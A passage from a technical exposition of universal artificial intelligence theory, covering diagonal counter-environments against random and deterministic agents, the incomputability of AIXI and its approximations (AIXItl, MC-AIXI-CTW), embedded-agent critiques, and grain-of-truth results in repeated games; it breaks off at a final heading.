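If the policy had a positive probability of never halting, the search might not end, and an environment that relied on it would hang. As with deterministic agents, a limit on computation steps solves this problem. It also makes the calculation exact. A program that runs for at most $m$ steps reads at most $m$ random bits, so each of its probabilities is a multiple of $2^{-m}$.

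### Paying for the less likely action

The new counter-environment uses these estimates instead of a single predicted action:

```
random-counter-environment(history, action):
    L_up, L_down = estimates of π's probabilities, within δ
    target = up if L_up ≤ L_down, otherwise down
    if action = target:
        return reward 1
    else:
        return reward 0
```

This environment is deterministic even though the agent is not, because it enumerates the coin sequences instead of tossing coins. Its program always halts, so it belongs to the class of deterministic computable environments. After any history, a policy that computes and plays the target earns 1 at every step, so the best achievable value is always 1.

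The agent does much worse. The two estimates add up to at most 1, so the smaller one is at most 1/2, and the agent's true probability of playing the target is at most $\delta$ higher. Its expected reward is therefore at most $1/2 + \delta$ at every step, whatever the history, and so is its value. For every $n$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] \geq \frac{1}{2} - \delta .$$

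For any $\delta$ below 1/2, the agent is not weakly asymptotically optimal. The environment can also shrink the error over time, for example to $1/t$ at step $t$, so that the upper bound on the agent's value tends to 1/2.

With $k$ actions, the environment estimates the probability that the agent will take each one, to within $\delta$, and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lowest estimate. The estimates add up to at most 1, so the lowest is at most $1/k$, and the agent's expected reward is at most $1/k + \delta$ per step. With ten actions and $\delta = 0.01$, that is at most 0.11, while taking the rewarded action would give 1.

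An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gives both actions equal probability. The program breaks ties in favour of up, so the agent's counter-environment is up-world. The agent earns half the rewards there, while a policy that always goes up earns them all.

### Why the environment uses an estimate

No program can identify the action with the lower true probability for every policy, so the environment can't simply reward that action. V'yugin (2006) faces the same problem with forecasts in *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting*. He notes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary real number is below 0.5, so he uses rational approximations.

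To see why, let $Q$ be any program, and consider a policy that tosses a coin until it gets heads, which takes $n$ tosses. If $Q$ halts at exactly its $n$th step, the policy plays down. Otherwise, it tosses once more to choose between up and down. If $Q$ never halts, the policy plays up with probability 1/2. If $Q$ halts at step $n$, that probability is $1/2 - 2^{-(n+1)}$. An environment that could always compute whether the probability was below 1/2 could therefore solve the halting problem.

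An estimate is good enough because it leads to mistakes only when the two probabilities are close, and a mistake then barely changes the agent's expected reward. If $Q$ halts at step 20, for example, rewarding the wrong action raises the expected reward from about 0.4999995 to about 0.5000005.

### Agents that remember their coins

The derivation so far assumes that the agent tosses new coins at every step and then forgets them. But an agent could toss all its coins at the start. Much software does something similar with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short *seed* into a long list of numbers that look random. If the seed is part of the agent's program, the agent is deterministic, and the counter-environment from the original argument gives it no reward.

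Suppose instead that the seed consists of 64 random bits not in the environment's program. The environment can still go through all $2^{64}$ possible seeds and keep those that would have produced the actions in the history. It then rewards the action that fewer of the remaining seeds would produce next. At most half of the remaining seeds produce that action, so each time the agent earns a reward, at least half of them are eliminated. The true seed always remains, so the agent can earn at most 64 rewards, however long it runs. If no seed fits the history because a different agent is acting, the environment rewards up. Every step therefore has a rewarded action, and the best achievable value stays at 1.

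An agent can also keep tossing coins and remember the results. Lattimore and Hutter's incomputable agent does this, since one toss starts several steps of exploration. The environment can't always calculate such an agent's probabilities from the history, because some histories have probability zero for that agent, and the probability of its next action is then undefined.

A fixed list of targets avoids this problem. Once the first $t-1$ targets are chosen, a program can estimate the probability, averaged over all the agent's coin tosses, that the agent plays up at step $t$ in an environment that rewards those targets. The less likely action becomes target $t$. Averaged over the coin tosses, the agent's probability of earning a reward at any step is then at most $1/2 + \delta$, while a policy that follows the list earns 1 at every step. If the agent's average shortfall tended to zero with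 probability 1, its expected average value would approach 1, which is impossible.

This derivation answers Lattimore and Hutter's open question by showing that no random program that halts with probability 1 is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments, whatever the discount function.

Programs that make random choices can still succeed in smaller classes of environments. Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a random number generator can implement their agent if every environment in the class is computable and another program can list them all. One such class consists of environments with finitely many states and rational rewards, in which the current state and the action determine the next state. The derivation implies that the agent's list of targets describes an environment outside this class.

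Leike proves that a limit computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if the agent's horizon does not grow too fast. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on this policy's action, but an agent that has to act at a particular time can't know whether the guesses have settled.

### An environment that only samples

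The result changes if the environment runs the agent's program only once per step, with fresh coin flips, and gives a reward of 1 if the player's action differs from the copy's. This environment is a *sampler*, and the one that computes probabilities is a *simulator*. If the agent plays up with probability $p$, its action differs from the copy's with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best policy always plays the copy's less likely action and gets an expected reward of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

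| Agent's probability of playing up | Agent's reward, sampler | Best possible, sampler | Agent's reward, simulator | Best possible, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The simulator's figures assume that its estimates are accurate enough to identify the less likely action. With the sampler, an agent that plays up with probability 0.7 earns 0.42, while another policy could earn 0.7. An agent that plays up with probability 0.5 earns 0.5, and no other policy can do better, because the copy is equally likely to play either action. Choosing both actions with equal probability removes the shortfall in the sampler but not in the simulator.

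The agent's reward in the sampler follows the same formula as in Death in Damascus, apart from a factor of ten. But the sampler runs a stored copy of the agent, so if that copy favors one action, a new player can exploit it by always choosing the less likely one.

Taking more samples makes the sampler more like the simulator, but only for agents that favour one action. Suppose the sampler runs the copy 11 times and rewards the action that came up less often. If the copy plays up with probability 0.7, the sampler rewards down about 92% of the time, and the agent's average reward falls to 0.33. If the copy plays up with probability 0.5, the less frequent action is still equally likely to be up or down, so no agent can average more than 0.5. The simulator is different because the history determines which action it rewards, so another agent can play perfectly even when the original agent chooses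 each action with probability 0.5.

### Matching pennies

The figure of 1/2 comes from the game of matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher chooses heads with probability $p$ and the opponent knows $p$. The opponent can show whichever side the matcher is less likely to choose, which limits the matcher's probability of winning to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, when the matcher wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

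So 1/2 is the most that any agent can guarantee against an opponent who knows its code but not the results of its coin flips. If the opponent also knew those results in advance, it could make the agent lose every time. It can always do this to a deterministic agent, because the code alone determines what that agent will choose.

An agent can guarantee 1/2 and still perform poorly. The agent that always tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 in up-world, down-world and alternating world, and never learns any of their patterns. An agent can do somewhat better by playing up until it first gets 0, then tossing fair coins forever. It earns every reward in up-world, and after its first loss it still averages 1/2 wherever exactly one action is rewarded in each round. Its counter-environment rewards down in the first round and up in every later round. The agent loses the first round and then gets only half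 of the later rewards, because it has stopped looking for patterns.

### Random forecasts and calibration

Hidden coins are more useful to a forecaster that only needs to be calibrated. Every deterministic forecaster has a sequence on which it is not calibrated, an example V'yugin credits to Oakes (1985). He reports that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this problem in 1998 by choosing forecasts at random. For any error $\Delta > 0$, they found a method whose calibration error is at most $\Delta$ on any sequence, with a probability that tends to 1 as the sequence grows.

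*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a related result by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer as a game. The forecaster announces the probabilities of the forecasts it might make, an opponent chooses the next symbol, and a random draw then selects the forecast. Vovk and Shafer use John von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that the forecaster has a winning strategy. The same theorem implies that each player in matching pennies has a best guaranteed expected payoff.

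V'yugin shows that this strategy needs ever finer forecasts. Suppose the possible forecasts are always at least $\Delta$ apart. The opponent chooses 0 if the forecaster has a probability of more than 1/2 of giving a forecast above 0.5, and chooses 1 otherwise. Like the simulator, this opponent can use the forecaster's probabilities but not the result of the draw. The calibration error, averaged over all steps, is then at least $0.25\Delta$ infinitely often (0.025 for a spacing of 0.1), either for the steps with forecasts above 0.5 or for the remaining steps. A forecaster can lower this bound by using a finer spacing, but an agent in its random counter-environment has no similar way to reduce its shortfall of about 1/2.

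### Sequences that defeat all computable forecasters

Each of these sequences targets a single forecaster. V'yugin's 2006 paper shows that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a program with access to coin tosses that, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, writes an infinite sequence on which no computable forecaster is calibrated. The theorem also covers forecasters that fail to halt on some inputs, provided they halt on every initial part of the sequence. For each forecaster, there is a computable rule that selects infinitely many steps, using only the symbols before each one. On those steps, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of 1s does not converge to zero.

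*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) extends the result to forecasters that make random choices. If a program can compute the probability that the forecast will be below 1/2, the calibration error is at least 1/16 with probability 1 over the forecaster's random choices. Foster and Vohra's method avoids such errors when the checks depend only on the forecasts, but V'yugin's checks also depend on the earlier symbols.

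V'yugin's sequences are incomputable, so they don't contradict the earlier result that every deterministic computable environment has a successful computable agent. Any computable sequence has a computable forecaster that is always right.

A forecaster that always gives a probability of 0.5 is calibrated on ordinary coin tosses with probability 1, so coin tosses are not enough for V'yugin's result, even though nobody can predict them. His program instead goes through a list of all forecasters, returning to each infinitely often. For each one, it sets aside some probability and searches for a long continuation of the sequence on which the forecaster always halts but often gives the next symbol the lower probability. Most long continuations contain many such symbols, because they make up about half of a random continuation. The program then assigns the probability it set aside to a suitable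 continuation. V'yugin makes these continuations so long that the forecaster's new errors eventually outweigh its earlier record.

If the forecaster fails to halt, the search may never succeed, and the program may stop writing. V'yugin keeps the probability of this below $\varepsilon$, but it can't be zero. If the program wrote an infinite sequence with probability 1, another program could compute the probability of each next symbol by going through the first program's coin sequences, as the simulator does for an agent. These probabilities would form a computable forecaster. V'yugin cites a theorem of Dawid's that a forecaster is calibrated with probability 1 on sequences drawn from its own probabilities, so this one would be calibrated on almost every sequence the first program wrote.

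## AIXI and its computable approximations

AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments. By the zero-weight theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent's prior can't include its own counter-environment, so AIXI's counter-environment must lie outside this class. Its rewards depend on AIXI's actions, which no program can compute. A program for the counter-environment would give us a program for AIXI, because we could compute the reward for going up after any history, and a reward of 0 would mean that AIXI goes up there.

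AIXI's class also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below, but it still excludes the counter-environment. In a deterministic environment, one reward has probability 1 at each step and the other has probability 0. A program can find the reward by waiting until its approximation for one of them rises above 0. So every deterministic environment in the class that always returns a reward is computable.

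The diagonal argument fails for AIXI only because AIXI isn't computable. Orseau proved that AIXI can still do badly in other environments.

### The proof that AIXI is incomputable

The zero-weight theorem also implies that no program computes AIXI, because AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, and no computable deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal for such a prior.

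Leike and Hutter prove the same result with a slightly different environment, which gives a reward of 0 as long as the player follows the policy and 1 forever once the player first departs from it. The argument is otherwise the same as for the zero-weight theorem, and it works for every universal machine, and so for every version of AIXI's prior.

AIXI is computable if its lifetime is fixed and finite and it has finitely many actions and observations. In 100 steps, for example, it can encounter only finitely many histories, so a program can store a table of its action for each one, although we may have no way to find the right table. But no single program can output an optimal policy for every lifetime $m$ it is given. The stored table still has a computable counter-environment with positive weight, but that weight can be too small to influence the agent within 100 steps.

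### How incomputable AIXI is

Planning is not the main source of the difficulty. Suppose the agent knows the true environment, which is computable and never ends, and the discount function is also computable. A program can then plan far enough ahead that all later rewards together contribute less than $\varepsilon/2$ to the value, and calculate the contribution of the earlier rewards accurately enough. Leike and Hutter conclude that some computable policy is *ε-optimal* in such an environment, meaning that at every history its value is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable value.

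When the agent has to use AIXI's mixture instead, the values of its actions are at best limit computable. If two actions have the same value, a program's estimates may keep alternating in which action they rank higher, so the program never settles on one.

Allowing a small loss avoids this problem. Suppose the program changes its choice only when another action's estimate is ahead by more than a margin fixed for that step. Once the estimates have nearly converged, no action can gain enough to cause another change, so the program settles on an action that may be slightly worse than the best. These losses could add up over many steps, but a margin that shrinks quickly enough from step to step keeps their discounted total below $\varepsilon$.

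A second difficulty comes from environments that may end. Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value with an infinite horizon counts only rewards in futures that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and then 0 forever. Under the original definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent chooses the second. They propose a revised definition that counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later ends. The revised values are more sensible and easier to compute.

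The table below shows which of the halting oracles described earlier are enough to compute each version. The first-level oracle decides whether ordinary programs halt.

| Version of AIXI | Oracle for optimal actions | Oracle for ε-optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, infinite horizon | third level | second level |
| Original definition, finite lifetime | second level | first level |
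| Revised definition, either horizon | second level | first level |

The first level corresponds to limit computability. Under the revised definition, an ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is therefore limit computable, which is Leike and Hutter's main result. They regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because no ordinary program can approximate anything beyond it. Under the original definition with an infinite horizon, even the ε-optimal version is not limit computable for some universal machines.

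The limit-computable agent also has a counter-environment, but that environment depends on the values to which the agent's guesses converge. The environment is therefore limit computable but not computable, so it lies outside AIXI's environment class.

### How close a computable agent can get

An agent that is slightly worse than Bayes-optimal may give its counter-environment positive weight, but that weight must be small. Extending the proof of the zero-weight theorem shows how small it must be.

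Let $\pi$ be a computable deterministic policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the highest value under AIXI's mixture at every history it meets. Let $w$ be the prior weight of its counter-environment $\nu_\pi$, and let $z_t$ again be the mixture's probability that the first $t$ rewards are all 0 if $\pi$ chooses the actions. After $t$ zeros, doing the opposite of $\pi$ is worth at least $w/z_t$, while following $\pi$ is worth at most $1 - z_\infty/z_t$. So

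$$V^*_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\xi(h) \;\geq\; \frac{w}{z_t} - \Big(1 - \frac{z_\infty}{z_t}\Big).$$

As $t$ grows, the term in brackets tends to 0 and the first term tends to $w/z_\infty$, which is at least $w$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon \geq w(\nu_\pi).$$

By the length bound, the weight of $\nu_\pi$ is at least about $2^{-K(\pi)-c}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$K(\pi) \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon) - c .$$

To stay within $2^{-1000}$ of Bayes-optimal, a policy needs a program of at least 1,000 bits minus a constant. The bound is very weak for larger $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is only about seven bits minus the constant, which may well be more than seven bits.

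A long program is necessary for a very small $\varepsilon$ but not sufficient. For example, a policy might take a million fixed actions, originally chosen by coin tosses, and then always go up. Its shortest program is probably about a million bits long. But it earns nothing in down-world after the first million steps, so by the same reasoning as before, its $\varepsilon$ is at least the weight of down-world, which has a very short program.

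There may be no computable ε-optimal policy. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which every ε-optimal policy that takes the agent's lifetime as an input would solve the halting problem, with $\varepsilon = 1/9$. Their mixture gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. The special environment behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent has observed a row of 1s followed by a 0. The length of the row picks out a program. From then on, action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends.

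The special environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probabilities up to that point, so observing the row doesn't change their relative weights. The special environment gives the right action an advantage of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the ordinary mixture can give the other action an advantage of at most 1/8. The right action is therefore ahead by at least 1/8, which is more than 1/9. We could find out whether any given program halts by feeding the agent the corresponding row and seeing which action it takes. No computable policy of any length can take the right action for every program.

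Under some other universal priors, even simple policies are nearly Bayes-optimal. With the dogmatic priors of an earlier section, departing from the chosen policy $\pi$ can earn more than following it only in the part of the mixture with weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so departing can gain at most that much. Even the policy that always goes up, if chosen as $\pi$, is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal at every history it can produce. This doesn't contradict the length bound, because the constant $c$ depends on the universal machine and increases as the prior becomes more dogmatic.

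Being close to Bayes-optimal for some version of AIXI's prior is therefore no sign of competence. Sterkenburg similarly observes that, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on its computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff–Levin predictor.

### AIXItl: limits on time and length

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to restrict its hypothesis class. Hutter considers this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, using a mixture over environments whose programs have at most $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ steps. An agent can compute this mixture by running all of the roughly $2^l$ programs.

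The bound on $\varepsilon$ shows which of the two limits excludes the agent's counter-environment. Suppose the agent plans accurately enough to stay within less than $2^{-l}$ of Bayes-optimal for the restricted mixture. Every environment in the class has a weight of at least $2^{-l}$, so the counter-environment can't be in the class and must be either too long or too slow. But its program needs only the numbers $l$ and $t$ and some fixed code for the agent. For $l = 1{,}000$ and $t = 2^{40}$, the two numbers take about 50 bits, which leaves about 950 for the fixed code. If the code fits, the counter-environment is short enough, so any program for it within the length limit must sometimes take more than $t$ steps.

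Hutter rejects this design for a different reason. The agent's planning time grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. He notes that in chess, the agent would be guaranteed to beat only players that search every line of play, and such players play very poorly if they have to move in a reasonable time.

Hutter's alternative, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of environments. He first described it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as a "best vote" among programs. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward under AIXI's full mixture.

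1. Before acting, it goes through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that prove, for some program, that the program never claims more than its true expected reward.
2. It discards any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ computation steps. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

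Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program that meets these limits, at every history. The result compares provable claims rather than rewards earned, so a policy's good performance doesn't count unless it can be proved quickly. AIXItl may also switch policies in the middle of a plan, and Hutter warns that one policy may be unable to continue what another has started.

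AIXItl requires an enormous amount of computation, about $2^l \cdot t$ steps for each action after a preparation time of about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Hutter would have preferred an agent that runs in time $t$ and is at least as good as every other such agent, but he notes that it may not exist, just as no computable distribution dominates all computable distributions.

AIXItl is a computable deterministic policy, so it earns nothing in its counter-environment. A policy that always took the opposite action would earn every reward. The obvious program for this policy runs AIXItl first, which takes far longer than the $t$ steps allowed to candidates. AIXItl couldn't select even a much faster program with the same behaviour, because it would then take the program's action, which is by definition the one AIXItl doesn't take.

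AIXItl considers many policies, but its code is very short because it stores the limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ and not the candidate programs. Hutter gives its length as proportional to the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$. By the length bound, a short policy can't be extremely close to AIXI at every history. If all three limits are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, for example, the program can store the exponent in about 20 bits, so at some histories AIXItl falls short of Bayes-optimal by at least $2^{-20-c}$. For a given universal machine, this lower bound stays the same if we replace the exponent with a much larger number that is just as easy to describe.

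Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's as the three limits grow, though he doesn't specify in what sense. He also notes that the approximation isn't equally good at every step. The diagonal argument shows why it can't be. Larger limits may bring AIXItl as close to AIXI as we like on any given history, but whatever the limits, it remains some distance from AIXI on other histories, which occur in its counter-environment.

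### MC-AIXI-CTW: limits on memory

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on ordinary computers. Its design replaces both AIXI's planning and its hypothesis class.

Exact planning requires considering every possible sequence of actions and responses. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are $4^{20}$ sequences over 20 steps, or about a trillion. MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search instead. It simulates a limited number of futures with its current model, records how well each action turned out, and uses these results to decide which actions to explore further.

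The agent learns by context tree weighting. A context tree predicts the next bit of the history from the bits just before it, and its depth is the largest number of earlier bits it can use. The method averages over all context trees up to a fixed depth, with more weight on simpler ones. This class of models is much smaller than AIXI's but still varied, and the agent can update the whole average efficiently.

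The limit on depth excludes the counter-environment. A simplified learner with a depth of zero shows this. It estimates each action's chance of being rewarded as (rewards + ½)/(tries + 1), ignores everything else, and plays the action with the higher estimate, choosing up if the estimates are tied. In its counter-environment, it behaves as follows:

| Round | Estimate for up | Estimate for down | Learner's action | Rewarded action |
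|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | up | down |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | down | up |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | up | down |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | down | up |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | up | down |

The rewarded actions alternate, but a model without context can't represent alternation, so it can only predict that both actions will rarely be rewarded. If we fix this list of rewarded actions in advance, a model that also uses the last action and reward can represent it exactly. The diagonal argument gives a different counter-environment for a learner with that much context.

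The same thing happens at any fixed depth to a learner that always plays the action with the higher estimate. There are finitely many contexts, so some recur forever. Each time one recurs, the learner gets 0 for the action it plays, which lowers its estimate for that action. It eventually switches to the other action, gets 0 for that one too, and later switches back. So the rewarded action keeps changing while the context stays the same, and no tree of that depth can represent this.

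The full MC-AIXI-CTW agent also plans by random sampling. As with other random policies, this can raise its average reward in a two-action counter-environment to at most about one half. If the random numbers come from a fixed seed in its code, the agent still earns nothing.

Veness and colleagues prove a bound on the mixture's prediction errors, similar to the earlier bound on log loss. It implies that if the mixture predicts badly, the class contains no good model of the environment. But the lack of a good model doesn't always mean bad predictions. In the table above, the learner's forecasts of its own rewards get steadily better, although its class contains no good model of the environment.

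They also point out that their planner would explore exactly as much as a Bayes-optimal agent should if it had unlimited computation and its model class contained the true environment, but neither condition holds here. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that AIXI itself will quickly learn an accurate model and then act optimally. AIXI does quickly learn an accurate model for the actions it actually takes, but Orseau's theorem contradicts the claim that it then acts optimally.

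None of this conflicts with the encouraging results that Veness and colleagues report on a variety of test problems.

### Deciding when to stop

An anytime approximation of AIXI, such as Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent, avoids fixed limits by improving its guess for as long as it runs. But an agent has to act at some point, so it needs a rule for when to stop calculating.

The rule could be to stop after a billion steps, to stop once the guess has stayed the same for a million steps, or to allow $2^n$ steps for the $n$th action. Each rule always leads to an action, so it turns the approximation into a computable policy. That policy's counter-environment runs the same approximation, stops at the same point, and rewards the other action. The same is true of predictors, as discussed earlier. Sterkenburg adds that if no program can decide when to stop, it is misleading to call the ideal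 within reach just because a program can approximate it.

Simulating the environment doesn't help the agent either. If the agent allows itself $2^n$ steps to choose its $n$th action, the environment's program first runs the agent for all of those steps, so the agent runs out of time before its simulation finishes.

An agent could also use a physical clock to decide when to stop computing. Its action would then depend on how busy the computer is as well as on the history. If the delays are random and a program can calculate their probabilities, the agent counts as a random policy, and an environment with two actions can limit it to about half the available reward.

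The choice of approximation also matters more than the theory of the ideal suggests. Two universal predictors eventually agree on data from any computable source, so defenders of Solomonoff's theory often argue that the choice of universal machine is unimportant in the long run. Sterkenburg reports an objection by Sven Neth (2023) that computable approximations need not agree in this way. So defenders who appeal to approximations because the ideal is incomputable can't then use the ideal predictors' agreement to answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

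### AIXI as part of its world

AIXI, like every agent in the dualistic model, acts on its environment from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game. Critics have used AIXItl to argue that such an agent would fail in further ways if it controlled a robot.

Suppose, for example, that a robot runs AIXItl and that heat or a cosmic ray can corrupt its memory. AIXItl might learn that the memory's contents match its own calculations. But it plans as if it will keep choosing actions the same way whatever happens to the memory, and this planning gives it no reason to spend resources protecting the memory.

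Another example concerns commitment. Suppose an inspector reads the robot's program and pays a large sum only if the program would later turn down a small one. AIXItl would take the small sum when the time came, and none of its actions can change its program, so it would not receive the large one. If we let the robot's output change its own code, it might no longer be running AIXItl after the first rewrite, and results about AIXItl would then not apply to it.

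AIXItl's defenders reply that any agent that knows nothing about its hardware would probably ruin itself if it could rewrite its code, and that a program written specially for the inspector's game succeeds because its author knew the rules. They also suggest a way for AIXItl to rewrite the rest of the robot safely. A protected layer could treat each output as a program, run it until it halts, then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl would still not understand that it could be destroyed and would have no control over the backup.

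The most important disagreement is about what AIXI can learn. Its hypotheses include simulations of a physical world containing a machine that behaves almost exactly like AIXI. Defenders conclude that AIXI could learn that such a machine exists and predict what happens to it. Critics answer that AIXI would still not treat the machine as itself, because its planning rule assumes that it will be able to choose its future actions.

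The critics accepted that Bayesian updating is not at fault and said their concern was with the prior. The defenders accepted that AIXI can't learn of a machine that exactly carries out AIXI's own method of prediction, and that the proofs of its optimality don't cover environments where mistakes are irreversible. The two sides did not settle whether AIXItl suffers from ruling out worlds with programs longer than $l$ bits. In Hutter's definition, though, $l$ limits the length of programs for candidate policies, not those for environments, and the environment constructed to defeat AIXItl has a short program anyway.

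These examples are separate from the diagonal argument. Unlike the counter-environment, the inspector's game is an extended environment, because the inspector bases the payment on the player's program. Protecting the robot's memory or keeping a backup would not earn AIXItl any reward in its counter-environment.

Wyeth and Hutter test whether a version of AIXI can treat its own actions as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only observations and rewards. Their *joint AIXI* uses a universal mixture to model the whole history, including its own actions. A hypothesis then gains weight if it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it predicts rewards less well.

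Joint AIXI has the same problem with its hypothesis class as the agents above. It chooses actions by maximising expected reward under the mixture, and this maximisation is harder to compute than anything in the class. So even if the environment is in the class, the whole history may come from a process outside it. Wyeth and Hutter find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

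In that case, the mixture can fail to learn even up-world. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to up-world's rewards tends to 0. This can't happen with ordinary AIXI's mixture, because that probability never falls below up-world's prior weight. Any such sequence must be incomputable, because if the actions were computable, the whole history in up-world would be too, and the mixture would learn it. A computable deterministic approximation could therefore never produce such a sequence, but an incomputable agent might.

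Rescaling the probabilities in joint AIXI's mixture partly fixes the failure. The mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if they are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class that never ends, whatever the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but leave the question open. They also don't know if joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence of actions that misleads it. Reflective AIXI avoids the problem because its hypothesis class is large enough to include agents like itself.

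## Hypothesis classes that contain their own optimal agents

An agent that is Bayes-optimal for a large class of environments, such as AIXI, is usually harder to compute than anything in the class. This is a problem when an environment contains other agents of the same kind, because each agent lies outside the others' classes. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that same class.

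Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, trace the problem to a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who repeat the same game forever, each with a prior over the others' policies. If every player is Bayes-optimal and gives the others' actual policies positive prior probability, their play eventually comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy. The theorem assumes this positive probability, called a grain of truth, but does not establish which priors provide it. For each player, the game and the other players together form an ordinary environment, so a class of policies for the others defines a class of environments for that player.

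### Why a small class works and a slightly larger one fails

Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The class contains, for every step $t$, the policy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the policy that defects only if the opponent defects first.

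A Bayes-optimal player with any prior over this class behaves like a member of it. Once either player has defected, every opponent in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, the player only chooses when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to a policy in the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action, the Bayes-optimal policy falls outside the class. For example, suppose a player believes with probability 0.9 that the opponent always defects and with probability 0.1 that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, and that each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Defecting first is worth about 0.239 and cooperating first is worth 0.222, so the player defects. If the opponent cooperated in that round, it must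 be playing tit-for-tat and will defect in the next one. The player's best plan is then to cooperate from that point on, losing one round to restore cooperation. This is worth 0.54, compared with 0.2 for defecting forever and 0.47 for alternating.

No policy in the class defects first and then returns to cooperation. Small weights on the other policies would not change these opening moves. Adding the new policy to the class allows new priors, under which yet another policy may be optimal.

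Using the class of all policies doesn't help because it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. The class of all computable policies is countable, but the diagonal argument rules it out.

### Two impossibility results from game theory

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of policies can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues summarise them as follows:

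- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as renaming its actions.
- *Purity*: for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- *Consistency*: the class always contains a nearly best response for each player.

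The result applies to repeated games, such as matching pennies, that meet two conditions. No action is always at least as good as the others, and the most a player can guarantee by sticking to one action is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them.

Matching pennies shows how close this is to the diagonal argument. Suppose the matcher has a deterministic policy $\pi$. Renaming its actions gives a policy $\bar\pi$ that shows the other side of the coin after every history, so the class also contains an opponent who plays $\bar\pi$. The matcher never wins against this opponent. A matcher who had learned to predict $\bar\pi$ could win every round, so $\pi$ cannot be close to a best response. Purity extends this reasoning to random policies by supplying a deterministic substitute that the opponent can contradict.

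Nachbar's theorem also covers incomputable policies because it is not stated in terms of programs. The diagonal argument uses computability to show that the opposite policy belongs to the class, whereas Nachbar assumes this. The class of all deterministic computable policies is closed under renaming and trivially has purity. A prior with positive weight on every member gives learnability. Consistency must therefore fail in games like matching pennies, where some beliefs over this class have no computable near-best response.

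In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved an impossibility result that doesn't require an opponent that copies a player's policy. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's rewards in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward, and after this change an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, at least one would exploit the other's predictable play. Therefore, with probability 1, rational players fail to learn to predict each other and do not reach an equilibrium.

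### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

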